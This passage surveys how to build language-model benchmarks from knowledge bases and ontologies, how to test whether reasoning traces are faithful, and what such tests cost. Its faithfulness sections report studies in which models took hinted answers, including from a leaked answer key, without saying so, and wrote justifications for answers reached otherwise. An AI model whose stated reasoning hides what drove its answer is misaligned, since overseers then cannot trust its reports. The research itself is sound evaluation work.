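Nobody appears to have published a Cyc-generated test of language models, before or since the 2025 proposal. One likely reason is limited access, since Cyc is a commercial product. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much Cyc contains.

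*Knowledge Graphs on the Web* (Heist, Hertling and colleagues, 2020) reports that OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, was available until 2017. Copies are still online. Its last release, from 2012, had about 2 million facts, at most about a tenth of the tens of millions of statements that Lenat and Marcus report for the full version in 2023. The facts are mostly about categories, such as which kinds of thing are animals, so they would mainly yield proofs of the form "every A is a B, and every B is a C, so every A is a C", which are among the easiest for language models.

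The OpenCyc figures come from *Evaluating CYC* (2016), a set of notes by the computer scientist Ernest Davis on how outsiders might assess the project. He assumes that nearly all of Cyc's statements are true, because people wrote them by hand, but he doubts how much of common sense they cover. There is no representative sample of common sense to measure Cyc against, and its makers had published surprisingly few examples of its reasoning, most of them simple inferences about categories. ResearchCyc, a larger version that researchers could license, had about 5 million facts. Few people outside the company had used any version of Cyc, and by all reports newcomers found it difficult to use.

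Patchy coverage is less of a problem for generating tests than for answering arbitrary questions, because a test needs true premises and correct proofs and can leave out whatever Cyc lacks. But if Cyc has many rules about vehicles and few about cooking, the score will reflect reasoning about vehicles more than cooking, and nobody could tell this from the score alone. Patchy coverage would also make some altered versions unreliable, since a missing rule may be the only reason the engine fails to derive a conclusion.

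The engine is easier to replace than the knowledge. Tudor and colleagues recommend s(CASP), an open-source reasoning program that returns a proof with each answer and can translate the proof into ordinary language. If it cannot prove a statement, it returns the reasoning for the negated statement, which would help with the answer keys for altered versions. A test maker could write the two Lincoln rules for s(CASP) in a few minutes and take the dates from a public source. With 1,000 dead people and 50 kinds of machine, those two rules would produce 50,000 questions. But all of them would test the same two inferences, so a varied test needs many more rules. Cyc's staff have been writing such rules since 1984.

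### What other sources can supply

The public alternatives differ mainly in whether they contain rules. In the table below, an *ontology* is a formal description of a subject's concepts and how they relate.

| Source | What it holds | Example | What a test maker has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, YAGO | Triples about people, places, works and so on | (Lincoln, year of death, 1865) | Rules that connect the facts |
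| UMLS (Unified Medical Language System) | Medical terms and the relations between them | (aspirin, may treat, heart attack) | Rules for combining relations, and the circumstances in which they hold |
| ConceptNet | Everyday associations | (knife, used for, cutting) | Rules, and when the association holds |
| Formal ontologies such as SUMO (general concepts) and SNOMED CT (medicine) | Definitions and rules in logic | Every viral pneumonia is a pneumonia | Most particular facts, and natural wording |
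| Cyc | General rules with exceptions, sorted by context | Animals have heads | Permission to use it, and most particular facts |

Wikidata is by far the largest of the general collections that Heist and colleagues measured. In 2020 it had about 52 million entries and 732 million statements, while OpenCyc had about 122,000 entries and 2.2 million statements. But OpenCyc was the most logically complex of the collections, and Wikidata was among the simplest. About two-thirds of Wikidata's entries were works, largely because it had imported whole bibliographies. A generator that picked entries at random would therefore produce questions mostly about publications.

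Volunteer edits and imported data can introduce errors into Wikidata, and these may be hard to notice in a multi-step test. If an editor changed the year of Lincoln's death to 1885, the answer key for the full question would still be "no", but the key for the fact probe would be wrong, and a model that answered 1865 would appear to lack the fact. Comparing each fact with an independent source would catch many such errors. YAGO is not independent because it is a subset of Wikidata.

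*Systematic Assessment of Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2023) generated about 446,000 questions from triples in four collections, two with general facts, one about biology and one from UMLS. A template turns the triple (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii) into the true statement "The birth place of Barack Obama is Hawaii", and replacing Hawaii with a random entry produces a false one. The set also includes multiple-choice and short-answer questions.

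ChatGPT did best of the eight models tested, with an average F1 of 74.0 on T-REx, a general collection drawn from Wikipedia, and 49.0 on UMLS. All eight models are long out of date, but the difficulties with the method remain. Scores depended heavily on the form of the question. On UMLS, ChatGPT's F1 was 83.5 for one style of multiple-choice question and 12.2 for one style of short-answer question. The templates could also change a fact, as when one turned the relation "may be prevented by" into "treats".

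Random replacement is a weak way to make false statements, because most of the results are easy to reject and some may be true. If a drug treats six diseases and the knowledge base lists only four, a statement that the drug treats one of the other two could be labeled false. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the knowledge bases were complete and that real ones often are not.

They also put false statements in some prompts while telling the models to answer from real-world facts, and these statements easily misled the models. The altered versions of the Lincoln question instead require the model to accept the false premise and reason from it. A test has to make clear which of the two the model should do, for example by using the word "suppose" to introduce a premise it should accept.

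Models did better on the biology questions than on those from UMLS. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because the biology facts came from Wikidata and overlap with Wikipedia text in the models' training data. That overlap is a flaw in a multi-step question if the training data also contain the conclusion, but not in a fact probe, which tests recall.

### Paths through medical facts

Luo and colleagues used one triple at a time. Newer tests link several triples into a path and include the path in the answer key. *2WikiMultiHopQA*, from 2020, is an early example. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes it as 192,000 questions, each needing evidence from two or four Wikipedia articles.

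Much of the recent work is in medicine, where UMLS already handles aliases. It gives "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and "MI" the same identifier, so a grader can accept any of them. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) turns UMLS paths into questions and orders them by path length. In one path, diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, which causes anaemia. *MediEval* (2025) builds medical statements from UMLS paths of up to three links and asks models whether each statement is factually correct and fits a particular patient's records. The records supply some of the context that a path alone lacks.

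*Beyond Reachability* (2026) uses three more medical question sets. BioHopR has 10,127 questions, of which 7,633 require two links. PrimeKGQA has 83,999 questions, each with a database query that retrieves the answer, and MedReason has 32,682 questions with step-by-step explanations. The paper scores a system's answer, the validity of its supporting path, and the two together, so a right answer with an invalid path doesn't earn the joint mark.

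Some of these tests do not involve the model's stored knowledge. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2026), the model has to translate a question into a database query, and the database supplies the facts. GPT-5.1 got 95% of the simple questions right and 88% of the multi-hop ones. Weaker models often wrote queries that ran but connected the wrong things. The test can detect such mistakes, but not whether a model knows that kidney disease causes anaemia.

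A path between two concepts also does not guarantee a valid inference. Diabetes predisposes people to kidney disease, and dialysis treats kidney failure, but dialysis does not treat diabetes. A generator needs rules for which links can be combined and what follows when they are, and a set of triples does not include those rules. Even when links can be combined, the result may hold only for some patients. Chaudhri and colleagues note that a drug can increase or decrease a gene's activity depending on the context, and that much biomedical knowledge falls short of established fact. The answer key has to include those conditions, or a model that correctly answers "it depends" will be marked wrong.

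Test makers also have to choose which parts of UMLS to use and how to match words in a question to its entries. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that these choices vary so much that two studies rarely use UMLS in the same way. It also warns against assuming that the shortest path between two entries is the most useful evidence. A generator that always used the shortest path could leave out the intermediate condition that a doctor would consider the real explanation.

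### Proofs from formal ontologies

Ontologies with rules come much closer to the procedure above. *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) generated proof problems from SNOMED CT and from ontologies of food and gene function. OWL is a standard language for writing ontologies. A reasoning program found conclusions that follow from the stored statements and a *justification* for each. A justification is a set of statements that together prove the conclusion, none of which can be left out.

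The model receives the justification, shuffled together with irrelevant statements. It has to pick out the statements it needs, reduce each to the part that matters, and write a proof in numbered steps. The researchers score the selection by dividing the number of statements that appear in both the model's list and the justification by the number that appear in either. If a model picks four of the five needed statements and one irrelevant one, it scores 4/6, or 67%. Software then checks each step of the proof. A step passes only if it follows from its premises and each premise was either given or established by a step that passed.

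A conclusion can have several justifications, so a model may give a valid proof that doesn't match the answer key. Yang and colleagues avoid this by using only the smallest justification and adding only statements that belong to no other justification for the same conclusion. The model then has only one set of statements that proves the conclusion. This doesn't work when a model answers from stored knowledge, because the tester can't control which facts the model has. In that case, the generator would have to list all the justifications and accept any of them.

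The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did well on SNOMED CT. Among its answers in the required format, 97.2% of the steps passed on average, and 93.5% of the proofs were correct throughout. For the open model Qwen3-32B, the figures were 94.2% and 72.1%. Both did worse when a proof needed more than a simple chain of categories. For example, proving that viral pneumonia is an infection requires combining the facts that it is caused by a virus, that viruses are infectious agents, and that anything caused by an infectious agent is an infection.

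Irrelevant statements also made the task harder. In a separate test without worked examples or a list of logical rules, o4-mini wrote fully correct proofs 80.3% of the time when there was one irrelevant statement for each needed one, and 56.0% of the time when there were twenty. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better.

Yang and colleagues also removed up to four needed statements and asked o4-mini whether the rest were enough to prove the conclusion. Its F1 was about 93% regardless of how many were missing. Deleting a premise is a simple way to alter a problem, and the reasoning program can confirm that the proof no longer works.

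When the researchers put the statements into plain English, the software could no longer check the model's steps, because it could read only formal logic. The model still chose statements almost as well as before, at 96.0% compared with 99.5%. A test in ordinary language can still score which numbered statements a model cites, and it can use inference probes whose answers the engine worked out in advance. A person or a model judge has to score the steps that the model writes in its own words.

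### Wrong answers that are really wrong

In *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) used a reasoning program to check wrong answers instead of choosing them at random. They started with a correct definition. For example, a grain boundary, the surface where crystals meet in a metal, involves exactly two crystals at an angle to each other. Software then created candidate wrong answers by changing one part at a time, such as "exactly two" to "exactly one" or "some", or "crystal" to "alloy crystal". The reasoning program discarded any version that still counted as a correct definition under the ontology.

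The method produced 112 multiple-choice questions from a small teaching ontology about pizza, 2,491 from one about materials and 15,216 from one about diseases. With four options per question, guessing would get 25% right. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 74.9% and 76.8% across the three sets.

The checks do not guarantee that a "wrong" option is false. If a grain boundary involves exactly two crystals, an option saying it involves some crystals is true but less precise. In the disease set, 52.3% of the wrong options are of this kind. Another 45.7% are statements that the ontology neither implies nor excludes, some of which may also be true. Only 1.9% contradict the ontology. The others count as wrong because the task is to choose the option that "best describes" the concept, so a model that picks one of them may have misjudged how much detail the answer needed.

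This happens because the disease ontology has almost 10,000 categories but only 26 declarations that certain categories cannot overlap. Without such declarations, a program can't prove that something in one category is not in another. Cyc's staff dealt with this for living things by adding a single rule to assume that two biological groups don't overlap unless one is part of the other. That rule replaces on the order of a hundred million separate statements for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. A test generator could use rules like this from Cyc.

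Even so, checking that the wrong options are wrong is better than assuming it. *OntoURL* (2025) is a larger set of tests built from ontologies. Vaidya and colleagues say it takes the wrong options for its 57,303 multiple-choice questions from related categories without confirming that they are wrong.

Wording is a problem for every formal source. Lenat and Marcus admit that Cyc's templates produce "somewhat stilted" English. The standard software that Vaidya and colleagues used produces worse phrases, such as "something that member of crystal that has some relational quality angle of misalignment". They had GPT-4.1 rewrite these phrases, giving it the logical formula as well. The rewritten text is grammatical, but its meaning may have changed. The relation in the formula is named "member of", which suggests that the boundary belongs to the crystals, while the rewritten text makes the crystals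 members of the boundary.

A person who knew the subject could catch such a change. So far one expert has scored 20 of the materials questions, giving them an average of 3.33 out of 5, compared with 4.0 from the model judge that filtered the questions. The two scores for each question differed by an average of 1.33 points, which is a large gap. The other sets had no human check.

### Rules that nobody could have memorised

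Public ontologies are probably in many models' training data, so a model may recognise a definition without reasoning about it. Vaidya and colleagues plan to reduce this problem by asking about conclusions that follow from the ontology but do not appear in it. *ProntoQA*, a question generator that Saparov and He released in 2023, can even use rules that are false in the real world. For example, a model might be told that every cat is a reptile, that every reptile has feathers and that Rex is a cat, and then be asked whether Rex has feathers. Its stored knowledge would not help it answer and might even lead it to the wrong answer.

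The generator makes new questions on demand, with a proof for each. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) used it to test models from 2023 and 2024 on problems of up to three steps with false rules and irrelevant statements. The "stall" in the title refers only to the nine months to August 2024. By then, Llama 3.1 405B got 98% of the answers right when told to work forward from the facts.

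To check the reasoning, they converted each written step and each step of the reference proof into triples, then checked whether the reference steps appeared in order, ignoring any other steps. A model was therefore not penalized for adding an invalid step, but it failed if it left out an obvious one. Saparov and He had already found that skipped steps matter little. With GPT-3, correct answers correlated only weakly with perfect proofs, and much more strongly with proofs that were allowed to skip steps.

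Questions built on false rules don't test stored knowledge, such as when Lincoln died. But the same proof tree can produce questions that do and questions that don't. A generator could keep the two Lincoln rules and replace the real names and dates with invented ones given in the prompt. A model that gets only the invented version right probably has a fact wrong or missing. If it gets only the real version right, it may have recalled the answer or used a shortcut.

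## Whether the written steps produced the answer

A model can store every fact in a proof tree and write only valid steps, yet have reached its answer before writing any of them. The steps are then poor evidence of how the model will do on the next question, where the same process could produce a wrong answer and an equally fluent justification for it. Faithfulness, meaning whether the written steps produced the answer, therefore needs to be tested separately from the model's stored knowledge and the validity of its steps.

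### Changing a step

The most direct test is to change a number or remove a premise in the trace, let the model continue from there, and check whether the answer changes as it should. Nwadike and colleagues turn this into a score, the *intervention faithfulness rate* (IFR):

IFR = (1/N) Σ_j [(1/|I_j|) Σ_i f_{j,i}]

N is the number of questions, and I_j is the set of edits for question j. The term f_{j,i} is 1 if edit i has the expected effect on the answer and 0 if it doesn't.

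Suppose a tester makes two edits to the Lincoln trace, changing 1865 to 1910 in one run and 1903 to 1850 in another. Either edit should turn "no" into "yes", but only the first does, so this question scores 1/2. The second question is how far a train goes in three hours at 60 km per hour plus another 20 km. The model writes 180, then 200. Changing the 180 to 150 should give 170, and changing the 20 to 50 should give 230. Both do, so this question scores 1, and the IFR is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75.

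The train question is the better test because an edit that only confuses the model could flip a "no" to a "yes" but would rarely produce exactly 170. For yes/no questions, the tester can also try edits that should not change the answer, such as changing 1865 to 1885.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran early versions of this test at Anthropic on a model with 175 billion parameters. One question asked what percentage of a population own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its trace to 20%. The model continued the trace and reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer. Because the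 answer implied by an edit may be missing from the options, it is best to use questions that include it.

They also cut traces short after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model needed the trace more for algebra, where writing steps raised its accuracy from 28% to 43%. On the easiest science questions, it got 96% right with or without the trace.

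In another test, they replaced the trace with rows of dots and saw no gain in accuracy, which suggested that extra computation did not explain the benefit of writing steps. That may not hold for newer models, since Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro answered more two-hop questions correctly when irrelevant numbers followed the question.

### When the model repairs the edit

Newer reasoning models often notice the edit. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disrupted the reasoning traces of nine open models on problems the models had solved. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9 into one algebra problem's trace, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the correct equation. Most models recovered from nearly every kind of disruption, and the two strongest stayed above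 99% accuracy even after up to five wrong steps.

A model like this would have an IFR near zero, even though it read the edited step closely enough to reject it. Long traces cause a related problem because they repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering or removing one step rarely matters, since the model can recover the answer from other steps. If the year 1865 appears three times in a trace, the tester should change all three.

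An unchanged answer can therefore mean several things, and the tester has to read the continuation to tell them apart. If the model openly corrects the edit, it was using the trace. If it reaches the same answer without mentioning the edit, the written steps probably did not determine that answer. Reports of the IFR should count these cases separately.

### Hints that the trace leaves out

Researchers can also change the question instead of the written reasoning. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 gave models misleading cues, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that models often wrote justifications for the wrong answers that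 researchers had biased them towards.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to models that reason at length before answering. In their design, which Young describes and reused, the model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a different option. If it switches to that option, the tester checks whether its trace acknowledges the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The models' unfaithful traces tended to be longer than their faithful ones.

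Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with hints that suggested wrong answers, and found 10,276 cases in which a text hint had changed the model's answer. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the traces as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size.

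The rates also depend on the judge. A second method accepted any trace with certain keywords and sent only the remaining traces to three model judges. Claude Sonnet 4 was stricter overall because it had to decide in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint:

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Keywords, then three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5 | 68.6 |
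| A professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

A trace that mentions the professor and then argues for the same option on other grounds can pass one method and fail the other. Such differences make studies hard to compare. Young reported a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure. He attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model.

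Hints that lead to right answers are the most relevant to benchmarks, because shortcuts also lead to right answers. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is common, a trace is least likely to reveal a shortcut when the shortcut leads to the right answer.

### What an omission proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A model combines many influences, and a short text can't list them all.

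Their strongest evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect the answer. They took traces in which the model had seen a hint but did not mention it, and put them after the original question with the hint removed. The probability of the hinted answer rose, so the steps themselves carried some of the hint's influence.

Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after question x and trace c, and let x_h and c_h be the question and trace with the hint. Then, averaged over questions:

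direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% with the original question and trace. Adding only the hint raises it to 30%, and substituting only the new trace raises it to 35%. The hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect, through the trace, is 25. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments with a professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. It was larger than the direct effect in some cases and smaller in others.

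They also had models write many traces for each question and measured *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. The formula is the same as for pass@K, but it counts traces that mention the hint instead of right answers. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model reached almost 90% at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. For two less conspicuous hints, extra traces made little difference.

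This is weaker evidence. If each trace had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 81% of the time, but a reader who saw one trace would usually see no mention of it. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints are evidence against luck, but a very low chance per trace would also produce nearly flat results.

The argument about indirect effects refutes the claim that an omitted hint proves the steps were irrelevant, but it also shows that a trace can help produce an answer and still mislead its reader. Someone who reads an argument for option C can't tell that a professor's opinion prompted it. A tester who suspects shortcuts therefore needs to edit the steps to see whether they affected the answer, and to plant hints to see whether the trace discloses what affected the steps.

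Researchers can also ask the model afterwards what led to its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test that inserts a thought at the start of a model's trace, lets the model continue, and then asks why its answer changed. The models did not reliably disclose that the inserted thought was the cause.

### Answers that the trace does not contain

A simpler check, which needs no edits or hints, is to read the trace and see whether the answer follows from it. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, did this for models that were counting identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Each model could count reliably only up to some length, which was never more than 627. With help from a language model, they classified 697 traces with wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), the final number could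 not be derived from the visible reasoning.

Some of those 434 traces described a method without counting, some contradicted the answer, and some named a number first and then "confirmed" it. Others broke off, so not all 434 are cases of reasoning written after the fact. In a separate breakdown of all 697 traces, only 57 were classed as cases where the model had settled on a number before counting.

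Dai and Fan read 80 traces that reached the right answer for rows longer than the model could usually count, and 30 of them contained no completed count. One model stopped counting at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right. Grading only the final answer would give it full credit, and checking the steps might turn up few errors.

Counting identical items is an unusual task, because a note made partway through can't be matched to a particular item. The same models did much better on tasks where they could write down each intermediate value, such as following a chain of links, so the 62% should not be applied to ordinary problems. The check works for any question whose answer can be derived, and it needs few resources.

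### Looking inside the model

Reading a model's activations can reveal an intermediate fact that the model never writes. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model that completes this prompt by combining facts has to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recall his mother. The researchers measured how strongly the activations at the description of the singer pointed to Stevie Wonder, and compared this with the same measurement on prompts that described someone else.

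They also checked that this measure reflected what the model had recalled. When they artificially increased it in most of the middle-to-late layers, the model usually became more likely to name the person described. This method looks for the singer's identity while the model is answering the full question, whereas a fact probe can show only that the model is able to name the singer.

Finding a fact in the activations does not show that the model uses it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) therefore follows its probes with an intervention that changes one intermediate fact at a time and measures the effect on the answer.

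In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) applied the same idea to written steps. Their questions required following two to six links between made-up names, with all the facts in the prompt. They changed one fact so that the model wrote a different name at one step, and saved its activations there. Then they patched those activations into the original run at the same step, without changing the text. If the model relied on that step, its answer should change to the one that follows from the new name.

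With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched an unrelated position. Editing the written name changed the answer as predicted in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model relies on its steps, by about 20 points on the shortest questions and 7 on the longest.

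Some of that gap probably comes from the patching. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time, so the method misses some real dependence. The original name also remained in the text, where the model could read it again. The result for a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, is harder to attribute to the patching. Its rate fell from 68% on two-link questions to 30% on six-link ones, although its score on text edits stayed 9 to 19 points higher.

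Other studies measure how early in a trace the final answer can be predicted. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their activations partway through a trace. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probes could usually predict the answer near the start, long before a model judge could predict it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes and the judge both began near chance. With DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The probes and the judge differed more with GPT-OSS-120B.

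Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, made a similar comparison at each step for nine open models. They checked whether the activations already favoured the right answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the signal in the activations barely changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of such steps with other text had almost no effect on accuracy.

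The 61.9% figure measures timing, which can differ from faithfulness. A careful solver who suspects an answer and checks it before stating it would produce mismatches. The text is also counted as having reached the answer as soon as it mentions the right option, even if the model is only considering that option.

Boppana and colleagues found, as Lanham and colleagues did, that the steps mattered most on questions the model could not answer immediately. But Li and colleagues found that agreement in timing was often lowest on the tasks where writing steps helped most. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a trace is faithful, though very easy questions are a poor choice for a test that relies on the steps.

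### When outsiders cannot see the trace

These three 2026 studies all used models whose parameters are public. Nwadike and colleagues point out that the developers of many leading models share neither the parameters nor the activations, so outside researchers can't repeat such experiments on those models. This is one reason they prefer tests based on written traces.

Dai and Fan found that some providers supply only a paraphrased summary of a hidden trace, and that five of the 122 reasoning configurations in their study exposed no reasoning text at all. A summary can leave out a wrong step, merge several steps into one, or make an abandoned attempt look like part of a direct argument, so step validity scores based on it may not apply to the full trace. A derivation missing from a summary is also weaker evidence that the model never wrote one, because the full trace may have contained it.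 This problem affects some of Dai and Fan's 697 cases.

A model's final response is a poor substitute for its thinking trace. In a keyword search, Young found that models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their thinking traces but in only 28.6% of their final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93.0% and 0%, so a tester who saw only its responses would wrongly conclude that it never acknowledged a hint.

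Outside testers also can't run the intervention test on a hidden trace, because they can't edit text that the developer withholds. They can still change the question, for example by asking the model to suppose that Lincoln had died in 1910, and check whether the answer and the visible explanation change together. That shows whether the answer depends on the date, but not whether it depends on the step where the model wrote the date. To test the step, the developer has to run the edits itself or give an outside tester enough access to do so.

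## What the tests cost

A final-answer benchmark needs only questions, an answer key and a script. A test of steps and facts also needs reference steps, a list of facts and some way to judge what each model writes. The tester pays for some of this once and for the rest repeatedly:

| Part of the cost | When the tester pays |
|---|---|
| Writing the questions | Once |
| Writing the reference steps and listing the facts | Once |
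| Checking the steps and facts | Once, and again after any change |
| Grading traces | For every model and every repeated run |
| Replacing items that leak or go out of date | For as long as the benchmark is in use |

Let S be the one-off cost, G the cost of grading one model, M the number of models, R the yearly cost of replacements and Y the number of years. Then:

total = S + M × G + Y × R

If a benchmark tests dozens of models, G can easily matter more than S, so it may be worth spending more on the questions to make grading cheaper.

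### A worked budget

If a benchmark has 1,000 questions with six reference steps each, and two annotators each spend two minutes checking every step, the checking takes 6,000 × 2 × 2 = 24,000 minutes, or 400 hours. At $60 an hour, that costs $24,000.

That covers only the checking. If writing each question with its steps and facts takes half an hour, that adds 500 hours and $30,000, so S is $54,000.

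Two minutes is enough to compare 1865 with 1903, but checking hard mathematics takes much longer. When Pandit and colleagues had experts label solutions to olympiad problems, each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. With just over nine steps per solution, that is about 16 minutes of labour per step, compared with the four budgeted. At that rate, checking 6,000 steps would take about 1,650 hours and cost $99,000. The hourly rate may also be too low, since 35 of the 52 annotators had graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field.

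Medicine is expensive too, since Recchia and colleagues' clinicians needed about half an hour just to answer each exam question.

### Grading every model

If two people grade each model's traces at the rate in the budget, G is $24,000. Grading ten models would cost $240,000, more than four times as much as building the benchmark. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticises research-level benchmarks that rely on expert grading, because other laboratories can't easily reproduce the results. It adds that checking a solution to an open problem in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, requires buying access to a private checking program.

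Chaudhri and colleagues also suggest a cheaper option, in which an expert questions the system for a few hours. This might cost a few hundred dollars per model and could reveal weaknesses that a fixed test misses. But different experts would ask different questions, so results would be hard to compare across models.

A model judge costs far less than human graders. Its price depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. Totals in *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) imply that Claude 4.5 Opus costs about $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Suppose a judge reads 3,000 tokens for each trace, including the question and instructions, and writes 2,000. Grading one trace then costs 6.5 cents, and grading 1,000 costs $65. If the traces are long and the judge reads 20,000 tokens and writes 10,000 for each, grading 1,000 costs $350. Grading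 each trace three times triples these costs.

A judge that uses tools and works over many turns costs more. In Gloeckle and colleagues' project, reviewer agents checked whether formal statements matched a textbook. Each agent read about 553,000 tokens on average, counting text again each time it was reread. At the same prices, that is about $2.90 per review. Discounts for reread text would lower this, but even at full price, 1,000 reviews would cost $2,900, about an eighth of the human graders' $24,000.

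The tester still needs people to check whether the judge is accurate enough. Having two annotators label 200 six-step traces at the rate in the budget takes 80 hours and costs $4,800. They may have to repeat the work when newer models write in a different style.

Fact probes avoid most of this expense. The small Lincoln test requires seven answers where a final-answer benchmark would require one, but a script can mark them all.

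### The price of a formal proof

Gloeckle and colleagues had about 30,000 Claude agents translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean. The agents finished in a week and completed all 340 target theorems and definitions. The researchers estimate the cost at about $100,000, or $200 per page and $300 per target. Their logs did not record the discounts for rereading text, and without any discounts the bill would have been $430,000.

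Agents that the researchers had to abandon, mostly because of technical problems early in the run, read about half of all the tokens read. Gloeckle and colleagues expect that better organisation alone could cut the cost by a factor of three to ten, to between $30 and $100 per target.

Research papers cost more apiece to formalize. *EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a project to formalize papers in economics and computer science with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By June 2026 the project had used tokens worth about $16,400 at OpenAI's standard prices, for 13 finished papers and about five in progress. That is $900 to $1,300 per paper, depending on how much went to the unfinished ones. A subscriber would have paid much less, because one paper used about a week's allowance on a $200-a-month plan. Garg attributes the difference to heavy subsidies from OpenAI, so the subscription price may not last.

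These figures leave out most of the human work of checking that the formal statements mean the same as the originals. Garg built a dashboard for this work, but people have used it little, and Garg calls human checking the main bottleneck. For now a model does the checking, and it may repeat the translator's mistakes. Gloeckle and colleagues relied on reviewer agents and checked only key statements themselves.

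The missing check may not be very expensive by comparison. If two people each spent ten minutes on each of the textbook's 340 targets, they would need about 113 hours in total, or $6,800 at $60 an hour. But they would have to know both Lean and graduate combinatorics, and few people do. They would also have to read the definitions that the targets rely on. Garg admits to being unable to tell whether the project's formal definition of one standard algorithm is right.

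Translation adds less to the cost of a benchmark if each translation can be reused. *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest* (2026) describes a method for choosing among several candidate answers to a mathematics problem. A model translates the problem into Lean once, then edits that translation for each candidate. With eight candidates, this cost 4.7 to 6.5 times less than translating the problem afresh each time, and it chose the right answer more often. The saving is possible because only the answer changes. Full solutions differ from one model to the next, so a tester who wants Lean to check the steps needs a new translation of each solution.

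### Items that leak or go out of date

Contamination is one reason to replace questions. Questions in a benchmark of unsolved problems also have to be replaced once someone solves them. FrontierMath's open-problems set had 14 questions, and its makers have already removed some for this reason.

Facts can also change. Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso (2026), in *Cost-Effective Quality Evaluation for Evolving Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of an athlete who moves to another team. The old fact was true in 2022 but false in 2024, so a checker has to know which date a question refers to. When one company buys another, thousands of linked facts may need checking, such as who runs each subsidiary. Marchesin and colleagues argue that maintainers therefore have to keep rechecking a knowledge base. With a limited budget, maintainers have to choose which facts to recheck first.

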